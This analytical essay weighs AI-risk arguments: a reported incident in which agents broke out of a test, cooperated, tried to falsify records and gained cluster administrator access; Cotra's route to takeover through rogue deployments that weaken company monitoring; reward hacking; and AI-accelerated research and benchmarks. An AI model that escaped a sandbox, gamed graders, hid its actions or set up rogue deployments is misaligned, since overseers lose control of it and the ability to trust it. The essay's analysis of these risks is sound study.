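It is too early to tell whether the repairs have worked. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June, before it tightened security. But the four cases it published in mid-October all happened in June, and it discovered three of them only in August or September, so a shortage of known cases from the autumn is weak evidence that the repairs worked.

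Even if LeCun is right about the cause, he is arguing that the agents were poorly controlled, not that they were incapable of harm. A leaky sandbox matters only if the agents inside can do damage when they get out, so his explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are too simple to be dangerous. Safety would also depend on every developer with comparable models building good sandboxes. If better safeguards cut the rate of break-ins from one run in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a company running ten million agents a day would still have 100 break-ins a day.

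### Cotra: more than halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, speaking only for herself, reached a much more alarming conclusion. She had expected that a few agents had escaped separately and looked for the answers to their tasks. She was surprised to find so many cooperating, some to the detriment of their own tasks, and working on ways to falsify the record of their actions. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. Compared with that, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

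In the takeover route Cotra has in mind, agents would first set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge or permission. They would weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, it would lose control of its own research, and governments that depended on its systems could lose control as well. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be able to take the first step within six months of August 2026, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

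Her "50%" refers to a distance, not a probability, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The number of agents working together rose enormously, but the agents had made little progress in resisting people who want to shut them down. Most stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that definition, the July agents misbehaved but did not go rogue.

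METR had already judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust. The July agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which supports Cotra because her route begins with that kind of access.

If Cotra is right, later incidents should last longer, and agents should start trying to keep themselves running and to hide from people as well as from scorers. Evidence against her would include much more capable agents that still stopped what they were doing once a test ended, or that could not set up a lasting rogue deployment when researchers told them to try. An absence of known incidents would be weaker evidence, because she also expects future groups of agents to hide better. This makes her forecast hard to refute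 from known incidents alone, so controlled trials and outside access to company records are very important.

### Danger without a will of its own

Scott Alexander accepts LeCun's description of the agents but draws the opposite conclusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he grants that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and that it may have botched the test environment. He also grants that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told, but replies "that's how misalignment was always going to work!" In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, without malice or any wish to be free.

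The mechanism is ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards any successful cheat that the grader misses. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks there is reason to believe this happened with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complicated cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* makes the same point more generally, that developers reward agents for convincing them that a problem has been solved.

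On this view, incidents should cluster around tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly. The July attack fits this pattern. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Incidents should also do more damage as ability grows, even if the agents' aims stay the same. In *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects that more capable agents will increasingly find their own ways to communicate, which could help them develop aims that their makers did not intend.

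Misbehaviour that served no task and resembled nothing in training would count against this explanation. The agents that gave up their own chances to help others seem to be such a case. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation spread from training in which it had taught agents to work together. That is plausible, but almost any behaviour can be attributed to training after the fact. A fairer test is to change the training and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions. If models trained this way still break into other companies' computers when they face an impossible task, bad incentives either explain less of the misbehaviour than Alexander and Bengio think or are much harder to remove.

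## Will the limits of today's models hold as they improve?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face also spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. A sceptic may see such weaknesses as permanent in language models, while a risk critic may expect the next version to lack them. Which of them is right depends largely on whether a model's weak spots improve along with its overall ability.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

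Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only through observation and experiment. In a passage from his September letter that Alexander quotes, he criticizes people who warn of AI risk for treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and then to a superintelligence that knows everything.

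Alexander replies that nobody needs a theory of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He accepts that improvement will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect this at the present level. Words like "bigger" and "more intelligent" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones. Alexander illustrates this with an April Fools' joke, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), which gives seven arguments that machines could never become larger than people. In his retelling, the paper argues that size is not a single quantity, because a snake can be many feet long and only a few inches tall, so it is naive to call any machine "bigger" than a person. But a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person.

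The joke refutes the argument that machines cannot surpass people because intelligence has many parts, but it is much weaker evidence that they will. A cruise ship exceeds a person in length, width, height and weight, whereas today's models beat people at some tasks and lose at others, which makes them more like the snake. Alexander calls this unevenness "spikiness" and expects it to stop mattering, because a system that keeps improving will eventually pass people even at its weaker tasks. That conclusion holds only if the system keeps improving at those tasks.

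As evidence that abilities do improve together, he cites the finding in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The study drew on about 100 publicly available models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model, then calculates the share of the total variation it accounts for.

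The share depends on how closely the scores are related. If seven equally weighted tests were uncorrelated, the best combination of scores would account for a seventh of the variation, or 14%. If all pairs of tests were equally correlated, that correlation would have to be about 0.77 for the best combination to account for 80%. A correlation of 1 means that either score predicts the other perfectly.

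So a model that does well on one of these tests will probably do well on the rest. Ruan and colleagues could also use the scores of models such as GPT-4 on simpler, non-agent tests to predict how well those models would do as agents. Both results support Alexander's claim that whatever made GPT-6 better than GPT-2 made it better in general.

But he overstates the finding when he applies the 80% to "any benchmark". The figure describes a set of tests taken together, and the factor may explain much less of the variation on a single test. The figure also depends on which models are included. If researchers tested children aged four to sixteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and long jump, one factor, mostly age, would explain most of the differences between them, but a single factor would explain far less among adults. The models likewise varied widely in the computing power used to train them, and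 the single factor may largely reflect that. This is consistent with Alexander's view that more training is what makes models intelligent, but it means the factor gives little information about how two leading models of similar size will differ.

The finding also doesn't place models and people on a common scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the general factor in their scores *g*. Alexander points out that researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. The political writer Richard Hanania, in an email exchange with Pinker, suggested that arguments over *g* had primed people to imagine one scale running across species and machines. Nobody doubts that people are more intelligent than rats, but that ranking can't be derived from a general factor among rats and another among people.

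For the dispute about catastrophe, an overall ranking matters less than whether the specific abilities needed for each route to catastrophe will improve along with the others. It is reasonable to expect this of abilities that resemble those tested by the seven benchmarks. It is much less certain for biology lab work, where novices in the 2025 trial got little measurable help from models that could beat experts on written tests.

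### How far away is the ceiling?

A model's low score on a test is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Ruan and colleagues describe scores with an S-shaped curve like the one METR fits to its time horizons. In the simplest case, a model with general ability *s* has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bs*)), where *a* and *b* depend on the benchmark. Suppose that *a* + *bs* is −4 for today's model and rises by 2 with each new generation. The scores of today's model and the next three generations are then 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. Someone who saw only the 2% might conclude that language models cannot do the task, even though steady gains in ability would raise the score to 88% within three generations.

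Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models followed curves of this kind and could be predicted from smaller models. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped during 2026, a recent example of why a near-zero score may be weak evidence of a lasting limit. A score that stayed near zero through several generations of models while other scores rose would be much better evidence for the sceptics.

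An unbroken upward trend is weak evidence too. If a quantity *x* grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling *L*, its growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − *x*/*L*). At a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%, which nobody could detect in data as noisy as METR's. If researchers could detect a 20% slowdown and saw none, they could infer that the ceiling was at least five times the current level. That is only a little over two doublings, or about nine months of growth at the four-month doubling time forecasters reported in April.

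Alexander is therefore right that nobody has a good argument for putting the limit of AI ability at today's level, but there is also no good argument that the limit is above what a takeover would require. Both possibilities deserve some weight, so a safety plan that depends on either one is risky.

Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is a better argument for a lasting limit. No system, however clever, can deduce how an unfamiliar virus will behave in human lungs. Someone has to run experiments, and cells take days to grow no matter who plans the experiment. This makes new biological weapons harder to develop than known ones, for which other people have already done many of the experiments. The same limit gives computer networks little protection, because an agent can try thousands of variations on an attack in the time a laboratory needs for one experiment.

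### Does AI need a new kind of system?

Some researchers think the design of language models limits how far they can improve. The Decoder reports that a growing number consider the big companies' approach a dead end and are looking for new designs. Yann LeCun wants systems built around a model of the physical world, to supply abilities he thinks language models lack. Others think the missing ability is continual learning.

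A model with continual learning would keep updating its weights as it worked, instead of relying on notes. On this view, a system that cannot learn a job by doing it will always need people to handle whatever its training did not cover.

Developers can partly make up for this by training each new model on what people and agents did with the last one, so that the series learns even though no single model does. This is slow compared with a new employee, who may learn the job in a few weeks. Slow learning would matter a great deal in a long struggle for control of a country, where opponents keep changing their tactics, but it matters less in a 20-hour attack on a computer network.

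If language models reach a limit, researchers can look for another design. They have already changed their method once, by adding reinforcement learning to text prediction, and the companies have the staff and money to search more widely if the present method stalls. The limit would then delay dangerous AI without preventing it. LeCun could accept that conclusion, since he expects machines to surpass people eventually.

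Nobody can say how long the delay would be, because discoveries are unpredictable. If a missing idea had a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance of finding it would be about 41% within five years and about 65% within ten. A society could do a lot in ten years, but it could not count on having that long. AI might also shorten the search if it can help with research that needs new ideas, not only with well-defined tasks.

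### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this question. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and, according to thezvi, held about 15 interviews with staff. Its public argument relies mostly on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

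METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the current acceleration. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but none of these can account for how long it has lasted, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.) METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own models accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

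Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some good reasons for caution about these figures, which METR itself gives. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. METR also notes that it could have underestimated the trend if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

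Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. thezvi observes that the scores of released models alone could also mean that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Only the scores of unreleased models rule that out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's decision to redact most of METR's key evidence. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

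Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much help the researchers must be getting. She neither worked on METR's study nor saw the unredacted version. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A model's ability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. In the example from Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace raises the yearly gain from ninefold to 81-fold. If computing power still improves only threefold, algorithms must supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress in one. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
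3. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
4. The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help. Cotra arrives at about tenfold.

She notes that this fits informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. The match is limited support, because her third step depends heavily on assuming that work and experiments matter equally. If work had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold gain in algorithms would need only about five times as much work, and with a weight of 0.3 it would need 39 times as much. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster individual does not mean an equally faster company. In May,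 when reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, METR had pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The more important uncertainty is whether the acceleration will sustain itself. Suppose the efficiency of algorithms takes 12 months to double, and each doubling speeds up research but makes the next doubling harder to find. If the gain in speed outweighs the added difficulty so that each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, the doublings take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on. Their total never exceeds 60 months, however many doublings there are, so progress would explode until something else stopped it. With a modestly higher ratio, such as 110%, progress would slow down instead.

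In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and AI becomes superintelligent within a year. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the result. Pinker's point about experiments could be decisive here, since a thousand AI researchers with good ideas still need computers to test them on.

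Anthropic's judgement changed quickly. In August it said its models had not reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, as Cotra reports, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

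Anthropic's policy allows this because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress. But a company's forecast about its own unreleased models is weaker evidence than a measurement, and investors were reading this forecast days before they could buy the shares. The observed figures are too imprecise to show whether the threshold has been met, though Cotra believes they show that it has. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7, slightly short of double, while the top of METR's range is well above double.

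In a September post, OpenAI said that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that at about the same time the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning that called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's figures for its agents are more directly relevant. By October, the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had risen to 46%.

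Those figures cover only tasks that staff handed to agents. Some of the rise could come from staff learning what agents are good at. Staff may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, in which case the figures understate the progress. A completion rate also does not measure how much faster the research goes. If agents did 46% of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go 1 / (1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast. With 80% of the work automated it would go five times as fast, and with 95%, twenty times. A few tasks that only people can do would therefore hold back the whole process, and a model that learned to do them would speed it up abruptly.

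### Does ability set the pace?

Even if AI's abilities rise rapidly, the world may change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on people and organisations, which will change more slowly than the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where "normal" covers inventions as large as electricity and the internet.

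Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. If a drug took three years to discover and nine to test, instant discovery would only reduce 12 years to nine. They criticise people who treat those nine years as fixed, and want to know how institutions could test drugs faster while still serving the trials' purpose. They also think that many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, make the opposite mistake of assuming that a superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

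Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap in AI research between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. This is compatible with METR's findings, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and heard from staff that AI mostly assists people. This gap matters for recursive self-improvement, which would need agents that can choose a worthwhile question and recognise a worthwhile answer. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models. If reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, one of the main reasons to expect slower progress would be gone.

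Their argument about pace is much stronger for AI's benefits than for its harms. Regulators, doctors and patients all have to agree before a hospital can treat patients with AI, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's network without anyone's approval. Slow organisations also delay defence more than attack. If the hospital takes a year to replace a vulnerable system while the time horizon of the attackers' agents doubles every four months, the agents will be able to handle tasks eight times as long by the time the new system is running.

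AI companies also use their own models long before most of society does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents plausibly had both the motive and the ability to start a small rogue deployment. Such a deployment wouldn't require anyone outside the company to buy, approve or install anything.

Kapoor and colleagues can answer that harmful projects have bottlenecks too. Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials, equipment and practice, and a rogue agent needs computers that nobody switches off. Kapoor and colleagues also recognise that society's defences are weak, and call resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. But building resilience means changing hospitals, utilities and governments, the kinds of organisation they expect to change slowly. If these organisations do change slowly, defenders need extra time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the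 pace of change can provide it, though they don't want slower AI progress to be society's main defence.

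## How is AI progress judged, and when is it fair to change the test?

Claims about what AI can do depend on the tests people use, and those tests have changed repeatedly since 1950. Several times, a machine passed a test that seemed to require human intelligence, and researchers then concluded that the test didn't require it after all. Sceptics can say that the researchers were learning from experience, while their opponents call this moving the goalposts.

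### Chess and the AI effect

The writer Pamela McCorduck described how, whenever someone gets a computer to do something clever, such as play good draughts, critics reply that it isn't thinking. People now call this the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites a similar argument by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that people redefine "real intelligence" to keep something for humans alone. Chess is the usual example, because it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won in 1997.

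François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the critics had a point. He reasons that strong human chess players impress us because nobody is born knowing the game, so they must have learned it with a general ability that would also help them learn other things. A program can get the same skill from its programmers' knowledge of chess, or from far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. Chollet concludes that developers can "buy" skill, and that the intelligence on display is largely the developers' own.

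Skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a program. People knew before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997 that chess programs relied on searching huge numbers of moves, so a critic could have said in advance that a win would prove little. Someone who said so only after the match may have been right, but their judgement deserves less trust the next time.

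### The Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden contestants and has to work out which is which. In the first version, a man pretends to be a woman, while a woman tries to help the interrogator. In the second, a computer pretends to be a person. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often in the second version as in the first.

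Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that organisers of a 2014 contest mistook this forecast for a pass mark. The organisers moved the goalposts in the machine's favour when they announced, on that basis, that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed.

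Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much better result in March 2025. Interrogators chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models were told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that role, their rates fell to 36% and 38%.

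Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no time limit. In 37 games, only one interrogator mistook the computer for the person. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the difference may come from the model rather than the extra time. Jones and Bergen's own replication gives better evidence about time. In 15-minute games, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56% of the time, the same as LLaMa's rate in the shorter games.

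Passing the test revealed less about intelligence than many people had expected. Interrogators judged ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to be the human 23% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, when it was given no character to play, 21% of the time, even though it is more capable than ELIZA. Bergen says that the winning models made mistakes the way a person would, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is.

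Bergen's reinterpretation of a test that a machine had just passed sounds like the AI effect. But Chollet had already objected in 2019 that the Turing test relies on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence, and that Turing meant it mainly as a device in a philosophical argument. The result still matters for the dispute about catastrophe because the test rewards deception. A model that can pass for a person in a 15-minute chat has an ability useful for fraud and political manipulation.

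### Exams, and an exam to end exams

Most AI testing now relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. They are inexpensive to run and repeatable. Some come from human education, such as the simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. Melanie Mitchell warns in The Yale Review that such exams rest on unstated assumptions about the candidate, including that the candidate has not memorised much of the internet. A system may also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

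Even a sound benchmark stops being useful when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. Scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability improves, so a gain that lifts one model from 12% to 50% would lift a much better model only from 98% to 99.8%. At that level, a few badly written questions can affect scores more than real differences between models do. Aragorn Meulendijks's compilation of scores from spring 2026 lists about 100% on a mathematics competition for American school students and 98.8% on HumanEval, a programming test. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

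Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to build a test that models would not soon saturate. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, one of which concerns closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew (University of Sydney, 2026). The organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools.

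The organisers had thrown out the questions that models could answer, so the 8% score understated how many hard academic questions models could answer in general. The later rise is more informative, since nobody could have chosen the questions to suit or defeat models that did not yet exist. But every question has a short answer that an expert already knows, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can choose a good research problem or notice that its own experiment has gone wrong.

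### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet wanted a test on which developers could not buy success. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, a simplified version of his definition is:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when the task differs greatly from anything the system has encountered. The full definition averages over a range of tasks. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after a million. They are equally skilled at the game, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

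To measure this, Chollet created a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as that objects hold together and shapes can be symmetrical. According to *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when critics of AI may change their standards, the best models scored around 5% in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024.

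Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but each puzzle combines several rules or steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next version, reports that people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds on one from the second. In 2025, o3 scored 3% on the second set. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

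The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from developers training models, perhaps unintentionally, on puzzles like those in the test. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and developers can then train it on the correct ones. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained which number stood for which colour. Its training data probably included a lot of ARC material. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones, as a person who understood it could.

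In March 2026 ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The score depends on how few actions it needs:

level score = (actions a typical successful person needs ÷ actions the model needs)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model that beats people can earn a small bonus, and later levels count for more. At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

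The gap between models and people is smaller than it looks. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so an average person might not score 100%. The squared formula also lowers a model's score when it completes a level using more actions than a person. Testers stop a model once it has used about five times as many actions as a person, so any level it completes earns at least about 4%. A total of 0.5% could therefore mean that a model had completed up to an eighth of the levels, by weight, which is still poor but better than one level in 200.

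| Test | Task | Early scores | Scores by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Answer expert academic questions | 8% | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, with tools) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few examples | About 5% | Nearly saturated |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combine several rules | 3% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard setup | Learn a game without instructions | 0.1–0.5% | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
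| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | Same games | No score at launch | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The figure of 79% comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

### Which setup is the fair one?

The last two rows of the table differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. In August 2026 OpenAI and the foundation disagreed about which harness to use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, where the harness discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model with its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and claimed a better result than Anthropic's Opus 5. The foundation replied that a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same treatment.

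A month later, ARC Prize published both kinds of score for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI advertised the higher figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the company for declaring the "AGI era" based on that score.

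The foundation did change its practice. It originally ruled out harnesses for official scores, because a truly general system should not need help designed for a particular task. But OpenAI's memory features were not designed for these games, so allowing them is consistent with the reason for the rule. The foundation also labels both scores and still publishes the standard one, so readers can see that the best standard score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months without any of the disputed features. The score with the developer's own software is often more relevant to judging risk, since anyone who misuses a model will use the best software available.

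### Has human-level AI already arrived?

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The term became popular because people wanted a name for a system that, unlike a chess program, could do many kinds of task. In February 2026 four academics at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that such systems exist. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

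Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they don't require a system to be perfect or master every subject, since no person is perfect or masters everything. Nor does it have to think as people do or surpass human ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation, expert performance such as gold medals in academic olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They thought leading models had reached the first two tiers. The proofs AI has produced since then are a good reason to think models have begun to reach the third.

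In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of holding hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". Their critics accuse them of nearly the same thing. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they consider the historical core of the idea of AGI. In a post quoted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro says people who announce AGI "shift the definition" from robustness and reliability to matching human behaviour on benchmarks.

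Both accusations have some merit. Models that can write a contract, fix a program and prove a theorem have the breadth that Deep Blue lacked, and a sceptic from 1997 would probably have counted that as general. But the definition in the *Nature* comment does shift. In the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story observes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand that it have a body as bias in favour of humans. They could answer that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, though much skilled work combines thinking with moving.

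Four definitions now in use give different answers:

| Who uses it | What counts as human-level or general AI | Do today's models qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence, with real depth, at the level of individual people. No body or autonomy needed. | Yes |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexible, reliable performance in new real-world situations | No |
| OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an expert panel must verify any claim |
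| ARC Prize | Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Not shown. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's may be so closely tied to one kind of puzzle that the test measures skill at that puzzle. Astra's success makes the second problem more pressing, because a model can learn these games in fewer moves than most people while agents at the same company still fail about half of research tasks that take a person a few hours.

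The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the habit of placing all systems on a single line that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. If no such line exists, "Is AI at human level yet?" has no single answer. Even if it had one, the answer would not tell us how dangerous a system is. Chen and colleagues use the oracle at Delphi as an example of intelligence that acts only when someone asks it a question. A system like that might count as AGI and still be unable to escape anyone's control.

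### What a pass is worth

Passing a test is evidence of an ability because systems with the ability are more likely to pass than systems without it. If systems without the ability turn out to pass easily, passing is weaker evidence than people thought. This is a legitimate reason to revise a standard, and it is roughly what happened with chess.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, explains why the link can differ between people and machines. A look-up table with a stored reply to every possible message could hold any typed conversation without being intelligent. Similarly, a quick look is enough to recognise a piece of fruit in a shop, but not if you know that someone has been filling the shelves with convincing imitations. It is therefore fair to count how a system produced an answer as evidence. Maudlin's point has less force against a new proof, because nobody could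 have stored it in advance.

The size of the update can be worked out with Bayes' rule. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that models lack some ability. They think a model would have a 10% chance of passing a certain test if it lacked the ability, and a 60% chance if it had it. In 100 such situations, they should expect these results:

| | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ability missing (80 cases) | 8 | 72 |
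| Ability present (20 cases) | 12 | 8 |
| Chance that the ability is missing, given the result | 8 in 20, or 40% | 72 in 80, or 90% |

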